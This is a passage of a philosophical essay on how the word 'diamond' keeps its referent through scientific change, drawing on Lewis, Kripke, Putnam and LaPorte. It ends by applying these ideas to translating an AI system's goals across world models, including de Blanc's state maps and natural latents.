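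So we should repeat the exercise with kinds, using the corrected descriptions to compare carbon in the diamond cubic structure with silicon carbide. Both materials are hard in the everyday sense, pure crystals of both are clear, and cut stones of both can be worth something. Only the first is a carbon lattice. Sellers routinely call the carbon crystal "diamond", and they call silicon carbide "diamond" only when they are lying or mistaken. The carbon crystal therefore fits all five descriptions and silicon carbide fits three. The fraud made one stone fit more of the descriptions, but one stone has almost no effect on what is true of silicon carbide in general.

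The carbon crystal fits every description at least as well as silicon carbide does, and fits two of them better, so it is the better match under any weighting that gives those two some weight. It beats glass, graphite and cubic zirconia in the same way. Ruby is a slightly stronger rival because so much diamond is cheap grit. But even if we give ruby full marks for "valuable" and diamond none, ruby comes out ahead only if "valuable" outweighs "carbon lattice" and "sold as diamond" combined.

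Once the descriptions have identified the kind, we can classify the stones by what they are made of. The grit is diamond and the fake isn't, although the fake fits more of the descriptions. This is better than scoring the stones themselves, because it doesn't depend on finding the right value of $w$.

It does depend on limiting which classes of things can be candidates. All five descriptions, exactly as ordinary speakers would put them, are true of the clear, expensive diamonds that are for sale. That class is therefore a full realization, and by Lewis's rule "diamond" should refer to it rather than to the carbon crystal, which is only a near-realization. The grit then wouldn't be diamond. But the clear, expensive diamonds for sale in Antwerp are also a full realization, as are those for sale on Tuesdays. With so many full realizations, the strict version of the method would leave "diamond"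 with no referent.

Papineau blocks this by restricting the candidates to natural properties and kinds, which excludes gerrymandered classes such as diamonds for sale on Tuesdays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) reports that Lewis later suggested a similar restriction, and that without one his account still faces a severe problem, because unintended interpretations can also make a theory true. The restriction is easy to defend for diamond. Diamonds are found in different places, and a clear one may differ from a yellow one by a trace of nitrogen, but they share a composition and a structure that explain most of how they behave. Even so, the five descriptions aren't enough to select the referent, because we also have to know which divisions in the new model are natural, and we can't learn that from the descriptions.

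Even among natural kinds, "diamond" has more than one candidate referent. It could refer to the cubic carbon crystal, or to four-bonded carbon crystals in general, including the hexagonal form. Nearly all the diamond anyone has handled belongs to both kinds, so the descriptions can hardly separate them. Papineau compares this with the word "mass". In relativity, both rest mass and relativistic mass fit what Newtonians meant by the word, and they had never needed to choose between the two.

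Papineau mainly argues that this sort of looseness usually does no harm. Suppose some descriptions definitely belong to the definition of a word, others definitely don't, and for a third group there is no answer. If only one thing satisfies the definite descriptions, and it also satisfies the doubtful ones, then everyone who uses the word is talking about that thing, whichever doubtful descriptions we count as part of the definition. Whether "cubic" belongs to the definition of "diamond" did not matter until the hexagonal form turned up. In such cases, Papineau advises tightening the definition.

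### Where weights could come from

When the result does depend on the weights, we need a reason to prefer one set over another, and explanatory power may be one. The carbon lattice explains why diamond is hard and why pure diamond is clear, but being clear doesn't explain the lattice. The philosopher Stathis Psillos takes this idea further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a scientific term refers to whatever satisfies its "core causal description", which is built around the properties that make the kind what it is. The encyclopedia objects that he doesn't explain what these properties are or how anyone could recognise them. The objection is fair for theoretical terms in general, but it applies less to diamond, because physicists can say which facts about a crystal determine the rest.

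Lewis similarly thought that some interpretations of a language are more "eligible" than others. Williams (2007) argues that, on a plausible account of what fixes meaning, this follows from Lewis's analysis of simplicity. If that is right, someone who takes "diamond" to refer to the carbon crystal, rather than to a mixture of crystals and convincing fakes, is applying the same standard of simplicity that scientists apply to theories.

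But how much a description explains depends on what we want explained. The lattice can't explain why natural stones cost more than laboratory-grown ones with the same grades. An economist interested mainly in prices might give the lattice little weight. We can prefer the physicist's ranking only if we assume that "diamond" names a material.

The evidence for that assumption has to come from how people use the word. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis treats his account as an empirical hypothesis about linguistic conventions and proposes to test it by finding out what an audience would say if a theory turned out to have several realizations. Papineau likewise suggests asking people what they would say if various assumptions proved false. We could ask a jeweller's customers what they would say if diamonds sold for a dollar each, and then if a test found no carbon in a particular ring.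 If they answered "diamonds have become cheap" to the first and "that isn't a diamond" to the second, this would be good evidence that "carbon lattice" has more weight than "valuable". It wouldn't be conclusive because, as Papineau points out, people may change what they mean when they answer.

It is hard to decide whose use of the word "diamond" should count. Lewis admits only platitudes that everyone knows, and that everyone knows everyone else knows. I doubt that "diamond is a lattice of carbon" passes this test, because plenty of people who buy diamonds don't know what they are made of. If it fails, the most useful description has no weight. Putnam's division of linguistic labour offers a solution, since customers who defer to gemmologists in effect adopt the weights that gemmologists give to each description.

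Deference can't have given the lattice any weight before the late eighteenth century, because no expert yet knew that diamond was carbon. Lewis considered two views of what happens to a word when the theory behind it changes. Either its definition changes with the theory, or it keeps its original definition. He thought that both views were defensible but had drawbacks, and that the second works only if near-realizations count. Both views give "diamond" the same referent, because even without "carbon lattice", the remaining four descriptions fit the crystals that merchants were selling as diamonds better than they fit any other kind of stone.

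Weights might instead depend on what people want to do with a concept. *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts* (De Benedetto, 2024) treats scientific concepts roughly this way. Psychologists call a concept "goal-derived" when its members have little in common except their use, as with "things to take on a camping trip". A saw maker cares about hardness and a jeweller about clarity. But if the saw maker's weights reflected only his purpose, his word "diamond" would refer to whichever material was hardest, and that may be hexagonal diamond. He would more likely say that he had found something better than diamond for his saws. What people want from a material is therefore a poor guide to what their word for it refers to. The exception is a rule written for a purpose, such as the French decree on "diamant".

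### Choosing weights to get the wanted answer

A sceptic will say that the procedure is circular. We first decided that grit is diamond and the moissanite isn't, and then worked out that $w$ has to be greater than 1/3 to give those verdicts, so the resulting score can't be evidence for them.

A formula fitted to some cases can still be tested on others. A lattice weight of 0.4 gives the right order for the grit and the fake, but it puts the buried black diamond (0.55) below the fake (0.60), so anyone who had chosen 0.4 from the first two cases would have had to revise it. But this test relies on our judgement that the buried stone is diamond, so it checks only whether our judgements are consistent with each other. It wouldn't reveal a bias that they all shared.

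Results that don't depend on the choice of weights are more reliable. The logician Holger Andreas has proposed an account of theoretical terms that ranks some interpretations above others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ranking is only a partial ordering, which means that some pairs of candidates have no rank relative to each other. Without weights, the black grit and the fake are such a pair, since each does better on some descriptions. The carbon crystal, however, does at least as well as silicon carbide on every description, so the sceptic can choose any nonzero weights and get the same answer. The identification of diamond with a carbon crystal is therefore much more secure than the result for the grit, which depends on the weights.

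There may be no correct weights for the remaining cases, such as whether "diamond" covers the hexagonal form. Papineau compares "electricity" with "caloric", the old name for a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. Scientists once thought that both were fluids and later learned that neither was, but they kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". He doubts that anything made this the right choice, and suspects that it depended on whether the scientists wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with one. This seems believable for hexagonal diamond, since people who make a new material would obviously find the name "diamond" appealing, but it would be a bad explanation of why moissanite isn't diamond.

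We could also avoid weights by making one description compulsory. Lewis considers the possibility that some platitudes are so important that anything which fails them isn't even a near-realization, though he neither accepts nor rejects it. If "carbon lattice" were compulsory for diamond, the jeweller's fake would not count as diamond. But if chemists had been wrong and no stone ever called a diamond contained carbon, it would also follow that nobody had ever owned a diamond. Many people would surely say instead that diamonds had turned out not to be made of carbon. Giving the lattice a heavy weight has nearly the same effect as making it compulsory. At $w = 0.5$, those stones would score 0.5 even if the other four descriptions were true of them, which is the same score as the jeweller's fake and below the pass mark.

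## Can "diamond" keep its referent if most of its descriptions are false?

A theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed around 1970 easily explains how "diamond" could keep its referent if diamonds turned out to contain no carbon, which is hard to explain with a weighted list of descriptions. They held that people attach a word such as "gold" to samples, and that the word then refers to everything with the same underlying nature as the samples, whatever that is. Descriptions such as "yellow" help people recognise more of the stuff, but they can be false without changing what the word refers to.

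Kripke also explained how the word reaches people who have never seen a sample. Someone names the stuff, and others learn the word from him and pass it on. Devitt, in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, calls this "reference borrowing" and stresses that a borrower need only intend, when he learns the word, to use it for whatever his teacher used it for. He doesn't have to be able to identify the stuff or remember who taught him.

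Putnam's best-known illustration is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. McDowell recounts in *Externalism without Essentialism* that Putnam insisted "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two apart. A diamond version would have two islands in 1700 whose jewellers have identical beliefs about the stones they call "diamond", but one island's stones are carbon crystals and the other's are a natural lookalike. On Putnam's view, "diamond" refers to a different material on each island, although no jeweller could say how the materials differ.

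Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, distinguishes Kripke's view from Putnam's, though philosophers often speak of "the Kripke–Putnam theory". He sums up Kripke's view as "essence" and Putnam's as "interest". For Kripke, what gold really is doesn't depend on us at all. Putnam thought that two samples are the same stuff if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends partly on our interests. He said the important properties are normally what a thing is made of and how its parts are arranged.

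### Ignorant and mistaken customers

The main argument for this theory is what Devitt calls the argument from ignorance and error. If speakers' own descriptions determined what their words refer to, they could refer only to what fits those descriptions. But many people can say no more about Richard Feynman than that he was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others. Many wrongly believe Einstein invented the atomic bomb. They still refer to Feynman and Einstein by name, so something other than their descriptions must determine the referent. Devitt thinks this argument is about as conclusive as philosophical arguments get, partly because the examples are so ordinary.

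He adds that Kripke's own arguments about kind words are mostly of another type, which aims to show that gold could have lacked the properties by which we describe it. But many people who talk about diamonds know little about them or are wrong about them. One customer knows only that a diamond is a clear, expensive gem, which is also true of a fine white sapphire. Another believes that diamonds are squeezed coal, although most natural diamonds are older than the land plants that coal comes from. Both can still ask whether the stone in a ring is a diamond, and the correct answer is no if the stone is a white sapphire.

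The example of these customers doesn't refute every theory based on descriptions, because a defender can replace the customers' descriptions with those of the experts they rely on. A better test would be a community whose experts were also mistaken.

### Goat's blood

Pliny the Elder was the closest Rome had to an expert on *adamas*. In his *Natural History*, from the first century, he calls it the most valuable of human possessions. Besides his false story about the anvil, he wrongly claims that fire can't warm it, that fresh, warm goat's blood makes it breakable, that it stops a magnet from attracting iron, that it counteracts poison, and that it drives away groundless fears. But he also writes that the Indian kind is transparent and tapers to a point at two opposite ends, and that engravers set its splinters in iron to cut the hardest materials.

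Those last details are the main reason most historians think Pliny's Indian *adamas* was diamond. Uncut diamonds are often octahedra, which look like two pyramids joined at the base, and little except diamond would cut sapphire. But Pliny lists six kinds of *adamas*, and historians don't agree on what the others were. One was heavy and the colour of iron, and Pliny says that it and the kind from Cyprus are *adamas* in name only. Several centuries earlier, the Greek poet Hesiod had used *adamas* for a hard metal.

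Pliny gives at least six false descriptions of Indian *adamas*, counting the anvil, and four true ones (transparent, pointed at both ends, very costly and able to cut other stones). He still seems to have been referring to diamonds, since we naturally take his claim about goat's blood as a mistake about them. A simple rule that a referent must fit most of the descriptions implies instead that his word referred to nothing. The samples theory implies that he meant diamonds, but so does Lewis's rule that a word refers to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that four out of ten is near enough. No other stone fits better, because no stone is immune to hammers or softened by goat's blood.

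The samples theory is also hard to apply to *adamas*. As McDowell notes, Kripke required most of the original samples to belong to one kind, but Pliny lists six kinds of stone, and it isn't obvious that most of his samples met that requirement. The theory gives a clear answer only if Romans judged the other stones against the Indian ones. A chain of borrowers doesn't guarantee that a word keeps its referent, either. "Diamond" descends from *adamas*, but so does *aimant*, the French word for a magnet, probably through stories like Pliny's.

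### Burning diamonds

People disproved Pliny's claims one at a time. Garcia de Orta, a Portuguese physician in Goa, wrote in 1563 that a hammer easily breaks a diamond. In 1600 the English physician William Gilbert reported testing a related belief, that diamonds can magnetise iron. He tried seventy-five diamonds in front of witnesses, and none had any effect.

The belief about fire lasted longer. In the 1690s Giuseppe Averani and Cipriano Targioni focused sunlight on diamonds with a large lens in Florence, and the diamonds disappeared. It wasn't clear whether they had evaporated, crumbled or burned. In Paris in the early 1770s, a jeweller named Maillard packed diamonds tightly in powdered charcoal, and they came out of a very hot furnace undamaged. Since the charcoal kept air away from the stones, this suggested that unprotected diamonds burn. Antoine Lavoisier then heated diamonds with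 a burning lens inside a closed vessel and tested the air that was left. This air turned limewater cloudy, a sign of carbon dioxide, and burning charcoal had the same effect. Lavoisier noted the resemblance but did not conclude that diamond and charcoal were the same substance.

The English chemist Smithson Tennant supplied the missing measurement in 1797. He heated diamonds in a gold tube with saltpetre, which provides oxygen, then recovered the carbon dioxide and measured it. Lavoisier had found that carbon makes up 28 percent of the weight of carbon dioxide (the modern figure is 27.3). A mass $m$ of pure carbon should therefore produce

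$$\frac{m}{0.28} \approx 3.6\,m$$

of the gas, and a diamond that was one-tenth something else would produce a tenth less. Tennant got about as much gas from diamond as an equal weight of charcoal would give, so there was little room for another ingredient.

This result couldn't distinguish diamond from graphite, which also burns to carbon dioxide. William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence found the difference in 1913 by reflecting X-rays from a diamond's crystal planes. X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ reflect strongly from planes a distance $d$ apart only at angles $\theta$ where $n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. From the planes parallel to an octahedral face, the Braggs saw the first and third reflections but not the second. An extra layer of atoms a quarter of the way between one plane and the next would explain this. Waves from the extra layer lag by $n$ quarter-cycles,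 so the combined strength is proportional to

$$\left|1+e^{i\pi n/2}\right| = \sqrt2,\ 0,\ \sqrt2,\ 2 \qquad (n=1,2,3,4).$$

The two sets of waves cancel in the second reflection. The density of diamond also showed that each repeating cube contains eight atoms. The arrangement that fitted both results puts every atom at the centre of a tetrahedron of four others.

| Description | What became of it |
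|---|---|
| No hammer can break it | Dropped |
| Fire can't harm it | Dropped; it burns in air |
| Goat's blood softens it, and it interferes with magnets | Dropped |
| It cuts other stones | Kept |
| It is transparent and costly | Kept, with many exceptions |
| It is carbon | Added in 1797 |
| Each atom has four neighbours | Added in 1913 |

On the samples theory, "diamond" referred to the carbon crystal throughout these changes. The referent was a carbon lattice in 1700, although no speaker could have described it that way. For anyone worried about a further change of physics, the theory's main attraction is that the word can keep the same referent through the next set of corrections too.

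### Several kinds in one stone

A diamond that a jeweller pointed at and named in 1700 belonged to many kinds. It was a cubic carbon crystal, a four-bonded carbon crystal, a piece of carbon, a transparent mineral and a gem. The theory has to explain which of these kinds the jeweller was naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the jeweller could have named the stone as a member of any of them.

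Pointing at more diamonds only partly helps. A yellow one rules out "colourless carbon crystal", which is too narrow. But no number of diamonds can rule out a kind that is too broad, since every one of them is also a gem. Only stones to which people refuse the word can do that. Let $S$ be the things people call diamond and $N$ the things they say are not diamond. Mistakes aside, a candidate kind $K$ must satisfy

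$$S \subseteq K \quad\text{and}\quad K \cap N = \varnothing.$$

If $N$ contains quartz, sapphire and graphite, then "transparent mineral", "gem" and "carbon" all fail. Cubic carbon crystals and four-bonded carbon crystals both pass, because nobody in 1700 had accepted or rejected a hexagonal diamond. The artificial class of stones that someone has called diamond also passes, unless we again restrict the candidates to natural kinds.

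Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, examine two standard replies. The first relies on essences. If all kinds form a single hierarchy, as tigers are mammals and mammals are animals, the first speakers need only have intended a particular level. But scientific kinds cut across each other, so there may be no single hierarchy. The second reply is that a word can refer partially to several kinds. Iikawa and Sasaki object that "this is water", said of XYZ in the sixteenth century, would then be neither true nor false, whereas Putnam's theory was supposed to make it false. This is a serious problem for water, but "this is diamond", said of hexagonal diamond in 1700, does seem to have been neither true nor false, because nothing about a jeweller's practice at the time settled the matter.

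Iikawa and Sasaki propose that later scientists determine what earlier speakers referred to. They point out that Lavoisier was still talking about oxygen even though he wrongly thought it was the source of all acids. But if mineralogists agree in 2050 to count hexagonal diamond as diamond, the proposal would imply that Tennant's word already covered it in 1797. It is simpler to say that the mineralogists will have extended the word's meaning.

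Putnam's appeal to important properties does better, at least as long as structure explains how a substance behaves. McDowell argues that Putnam's own example undermines it, because if XYZ behaved exactly like water, chemical structure would no longer explain how liquids behave, and chemists would lose their reason for treating structure as important. A sufficiently strange new physics could also remove the reason for treating diamond's structure as important. Replacing partless atoms with nuclei and electrons doesn't remove it, because the arrangement of the nuclei and electrons explains the stone's hardness and clarity better than the old theory did.

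### Jade, ruby and charcoal

Sometimes the samples turn out not to be all the same kind of thing. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, for thousands of years when large amounts of jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, began to arrive from Burma in the eighteenth century. The French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that they were different minerals, but "jade" still refers to both. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* describes this as a decision by experts that jade was two kinds, which did not change how the public used the word. McDowell reports Kripke's similar view that if the original samples of gold had been half one kind and half another, we might have spoken of two kinds of gold or given up the word.

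In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that the sentence "whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the language of earlier speakers, and that scientists made it true by refining the words rather than discovering that it had been true all along. Metapsychology's review of the book compares the Chinese who first encountered jadeite with visitors to Twin Earth. By Putnam's reasoning, they should have refused to call it jade. After some debate they accepted it as jade, and on LaPorte's view either choice would have been a legitimate refinement.

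Gem names also show that a shared structure isn't always enough to extend a name to another stone. "Topaz" once applied only to yellow stones, and people extended it to blue ones with essentially the same structure. But they didn't extend "ruby" to blue corundum, which has the same crystal structure as ruby and is called sapphire.

In the same part of his argument, LaPorte discusses Tennant's discovery that diamond and charcoal are chemically the same. Nobody began calling charcoal diamond as a result, which is a problem for any theory on which composition alone settles what a word refers to. Putnam's theory avoids this problem because it also considers how the parts are arranged, and the Braggs later found that diamond's arrangement was distinctive. Ruby is a stronger example for LaPorte, because ruby and sapphire differ only in colour and the traces of other elements that cause it.

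Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, attacks another of LaPorte's examples. LaPorte imagines a planet with an ocean of heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope with an extra neutron. He argues that we could have decided that this liquid, which he calls "dwater", wasn't water. Massimi replies that such a decision would have had little scientific credibility. Only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in natural water are deuterium, so there was no natural sample to name, and chemists classify elements by nuclear charge rather than weight. She also argues that a good kind word must be projectible, meaning that we can reliably infer from examined samples to unexamined ones. According to Massimi, "dwater" passes this test only if we assume that the liquid's composition fixes what the word refers to, an assumption LaPorte rejects.

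Massimi seems right about isotopes. Her first objection applies well to diamonds made of carbon-13, which chemists treated as diamond without needing to make a new decision. LaPorte seems right about hexagonal diamond, where the objection doesn't apply. Hexagonal diamond has a different structure and can be named from actual samples, and physicists can project what they learn from one good crystal to the next.

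However the two disputes are settled, "diamond is carbon" was a discovery rather than a decision about how to use the word. In 1797 the two serious candidates for what "diamond" referred to were cubic carbon crystals and four-bonded carbon crystals. Both are carbon, so Tennant discovered something true of whichever one the word referred to.

### The samples as one more description

A defender of descriptions can try to make the rival theory part of the description. According to this proposal, called causal descriptivism, speakers associate a word with the description "whatever stands in relation $R$ to my use of this word", where $R$ is the link that Kripke's theory describes. For "diamond", the extra description might be "has the same underlying nature as most of the stones that gave us the word". Devitt lists Lewis among the proposal's supporters.

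Adding this description repairs the weighted list. Suppose that "carbon lattice" and the new description each get a weight of 0.3, and that "hard", "clear", "valuable" and "sold as diamond" get 0.1 each. With the earlier pass mark of 0.6, the scores are:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Black diamond grit | 0.8 |
| Buried black diamond | 0.7 |
| Jewellers' diamonds, if chemists had been wrong about carbon | 0.7 |
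| Moissanite sold as diamond | 0.4 |

Every case now gives the verdict most people would want, including the one in which diamonds contain no carbon. The weights are still chosen by hand, but excluding the fake no longer requires making carbon compulsory.

Devitt calls causal descriptivism "ingenious, but fishy". He objects that ordinary speakers would have to know what $R$ is, when even the philosophers who study reference haven't fully worked it out. He also considers the description redundant. If the word stands in relation $R$ to diamond, that alone explains why it refers to diamond, whether or not the speaker has the description in mind.

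These are good objections to causal descriptivism as an account of what speakers have in mind. They matter less to someone searching a new world model for diamond, who has to write $R$ down and look for whatever satisfies it, even if no jeweller has ever thought about $R$. The qua problem is a bigger obstacle. Iikawa and Sasaki point out that a description that mentions only a causal link inherits the problem, because the same stones link the word to diamond, to carbon and to gems. The phrase "the same underlying nature" helps only once we have said how much similarity counts as the same. The search therefore needs samples, some idea of which similarities matter, and at least the description "a kind of solid material".

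### Rice in a restaurant

If Kripke and Putnam are right about how people use kind words, ordinary speakers should classify things by their hidden nature even when appearances suggest otherwise. Experimental results are mixed, and Martí reviews them critically in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) found that context mattered. People deciding whether something was a salmon tended to rely on superficial features when the story was about the law. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2021), who had participants use kind words as well as judge sentences true or false, concluded that both deep structure and appearance help determine what the words refer to.

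Devitt and Porter, who had hoped to confirm the causal theory, used similar methods in 2021. Some participants read a story and chose between a statement that fit the causal theory and one that fit a theory based on descriptions. They split close to 50–50. Other groups judged whether just one of the statements was true, and clear majorities accepted whichever one they saw.

If the groups were alike, some people would have accepted both statements. If a share $a$ accepts one statement and a share $b$ accepts the other, at least $a+b-1$ would accept both. For example, if each share were 70 percent, at least 40 percent would accept both. Devitt and Porter infer that both kinds of reference occur, even within one person. But people tend to agree with any single statement an experimenter shows them, which would produce the same pattern.

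In one of their stories, a laboratory makes a seed that looks, tastes and nourishes like rice but has completely different genes, and a chef serves it as rice. Most answers fitted the causal theory, but a substantial minority counted the new seed as rice. The disagreement persisted when the story moved from the restaurant to a botany class, where answers based on appearance were more common. For "Rio de Janeiro Myrtle", a plant name with little practical use, the results supported the causal theory. Devitt and Porter therefore suggested in 2023 that the answers depend on whether a word is of practical interest, not on the context.

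Martí replies that Kripke and Putnam never claimed that all kind words work without descriptions. They needed to show only that reference without descriptions is possible, and Putnam allowed that someone might call XYZ "water" when using it as water. She also distrusts quick answers to stories in which nothing is at stake, and asks whether anyone would order the new "rice" for a friend with severe allergies. Her question shows that hidden differences matter to us, but a cautious diner could call the seed rice and still refuse to order it for the friend. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment itself, where several participants thought the researchers were asking whether the chef had behaved immorally or illegally. This suggests that they found "rice" on the menu misleading.

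The test words in Martí's review don't include "diamond" or any other mineral name. By Devitt and Porter's hypothesis, "diamond" should produce divided answers, since jewellers and saw makers both have practical uses for the material. The jewellery trade suggests less division, at least over lookalikes, since jewellers didn't start counting moissanite as diamond even when their probes misidentified it.

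## Can a general procedure find diamond in a new world model?

So far, finding what "diamond" refers to has required people to judge which descriptions matter most, which kinds are natural and which similarities between samples count. A general procedure would compare the old world model with the new one and work out what each old concept corresponds to, without anyone weighing the descriptions. Most people who have tried to write such a procedure had AI systems in mind, but one that works for computer models should in principle also work for scientific theories.

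### De Blanc's pair of maps

After defining ontological crises, de Blanc proposed a way of translating goals between small models. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensation, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The model therefore consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action, $T^x$, and one table of sensation probabilities, $A$.

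The old model (0) and the new one (1) have the same actions and sensations but different states. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. He writes $\psi$ as $\phi^{-1}$, although it needn't be a true inverse. Both maps are stochastic, so one state can correspond to several others with different probabilities.

With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with $\phi$, look up the action in the old table, and translate the result back with $\psi$. The answer should be close to what the new table gives directly. De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

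$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who expects $Q$ when the true probabilities are $P$. It is zero if the two match, and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that can happen. He adds up the divergences over all states and chooses the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\|A_1\psi).$$

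(The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each sensation term, which makes the table sizes disagree. This version follows his explanation in words.)

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. The best result from ten runs was:

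| New place | Old place |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Middle | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The agent's sensations determine where $\phi$ sends the ends. If $\phi$ sent the new right end to an old interior place, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end there, but the agent sees the right end, so the divergence would be infinite. To translate the goal, we give each new place the average value of the old places it maps to. The right end gets 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

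The middle place doesn't translate nearly as well. Suppose the agent steps right from it. With probability 0.503, $\phi$ maps the agent to the old second place, and the step takes it to the old third place. $\psi$ maps that to the new fourth place, the correct answer, with probability 0.715. The correct answer therefore gets a probability of only 0.36, while the right end, two steps away, gets about 0.50. De Blanc's observation that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information holds for the ends, but the new middle place comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, less than for either of its neighbours.

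If the goal had been to stand at the old third place, the new fourth place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The middle place would get that value because no old place corresponds to it, not because the agent was unsure where it was standing. Similarly, nothing in the way jewellers used "diamond" in 1700 settled whether the word covered the hexagonal form.

### From the corridor to a crystal

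De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. His search also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, though a better pair exists. In a five-place corridor, anybody can see that the best maps are sensible. With an unfamiliar physics, a bad local optimum might look just as convincing as the best pair.

In a LessWrong discussion of de Blanc's paper, one reader thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms because changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places. The asymmetry matters little here, because the total includes predictions in both directions and stays the same if the old and new models swap roles. But other measures of closeness would give somewhat different maps, and de Blanc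 doesn't argue for this one.

To apply the method to diamond, we could give the value 1 to every old state in which there is a diamond on the jeweller's tray and 0 to the rest. The map $\phi$ would then give each new state a value between 0 and 1. But the number of states is a serious obstacle. A block of 64 sites, each holding either carbon or silicon, has $2^{64}$ states, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, and its transition table has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ entries. These counts ignore the positions of the atoms, which vary continuously, and de Blanc left continuous models for others to work out.

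He also left open what to do when an agent gets new sensors. Much of what we know about diamond's structure came from X-rays, and a model from 1890 has no entry for an X-ray pattern. Errors in the old physics also cause trouble. If atoms never change type in the old model, carbon can't become nitrogen, but carbon-14 does in the new model. With exact maps, the old model would rule this decay out, which would make the total infinite. The best maps would therefore have to confuse carbon with nitrogen very occasionally to allow for the decay.

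### Searching for a structure or a cause

Instead of translating a whole model, we could search the new one for diamond. Arbital suggests two ways to do this, both of which need a model in a format that people can read. The hope is that any good model in such a format will already have a category for diamond, perhaps as number 803,844 in a list. We would then have to find the right entry.

One suggestion is to write down the structure diamond should have in the model and search for it again whenever the model changes. The earlier template, with six each of three smaller things, works only for someone who already knows about protons, neutrons and electrons. A programmer who knew only about atoms would have to use a vaguer template, such as "things bound to four similar things", which also fits silicon, germanium and the water molecules in ordinary ice. A more detailed template could rule these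 out, but it may assume too much about the new physics.

The other suggestion is to collect labelled pictures of diamonds and look for what caused them according to the new model. This requires no knowledge of what diamond consists of, so it is close to the samples theory of reference. But every picture has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the camera and the photographer. Comparing many pictures helps, because using a different lamp in each one rules out the lamp. The person who wrote the labels is harder to rule out. If she sometimes mistakes moissanite for diamond, "looks like diamond to her" explains the labels better than "is diamond" does, and a search that fits the labels perfectly will find that cause.

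Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it names after the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI system might believe that powerful beings far away are running simulations of it, and conclude that one of those beings, rather than a stone, is the most probable cause of its pictures.

If a search finds several matches, Arbital recommends asking the programmers which one they meant rather than averaging over the matches. But the AI would then have to find the programmers in its new model, and "programmer" might be as hard to translate as "diamond". Human physicists don't have this difficulty because they can still find a jeweller's shop when their beliefs about quarks change.

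### Learning the word again

A commenter on Arbital objected that a system could skip these searches and simply relearn "diamond" under the new physics, since it first learned the word by connecting language with a world it did not yet know. Six months later, the commenter still considered the objection serious and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way.

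There is some evidence that relearning would work. Wentworth and Lorell point out that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations, and that these often match human concepts. A learner with a new theory could also use its old concept to label thousands of stones and then learn from those.

The best reply is that relearning preserves only the labels on the examples, and many concepts fit the same labels. Suppose a tray holds fifty ordinary diamonds and fifty pieces of glass. "Cubic carbon crystal", "four-bonded carbon crystal" and "thing that scratches sapphire" all sort the tray correctly. A learner might settle on the first concept under the old physics and the third under the new one, if its new model makes scratching simpler to describe. It would still sort the tray correctly, but it would now count hexagonal diamond and cubic boron nitride as diamond.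 So relearning is a good method if different learners settle on the same concept, and we need to know when they will.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about this question in terms of latent variables, the quantities that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Two theorists, Alice and Bob, might explain the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions.

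- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In symbols, $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion doesn't help us predict those in the other. This is encouraging because de Blanc feared that an agent would lose the concept of temperature when atoms disappeared from its ontology.

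According to the theorem, if Alice's latent variable is natural, she can work it out from any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and agree on how to divide the evidence into those two parts. It holds because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each carry the information in Alice's variable (redundancy), and Bob's variable accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share (mediation), so Bob's variable must contain that information too.

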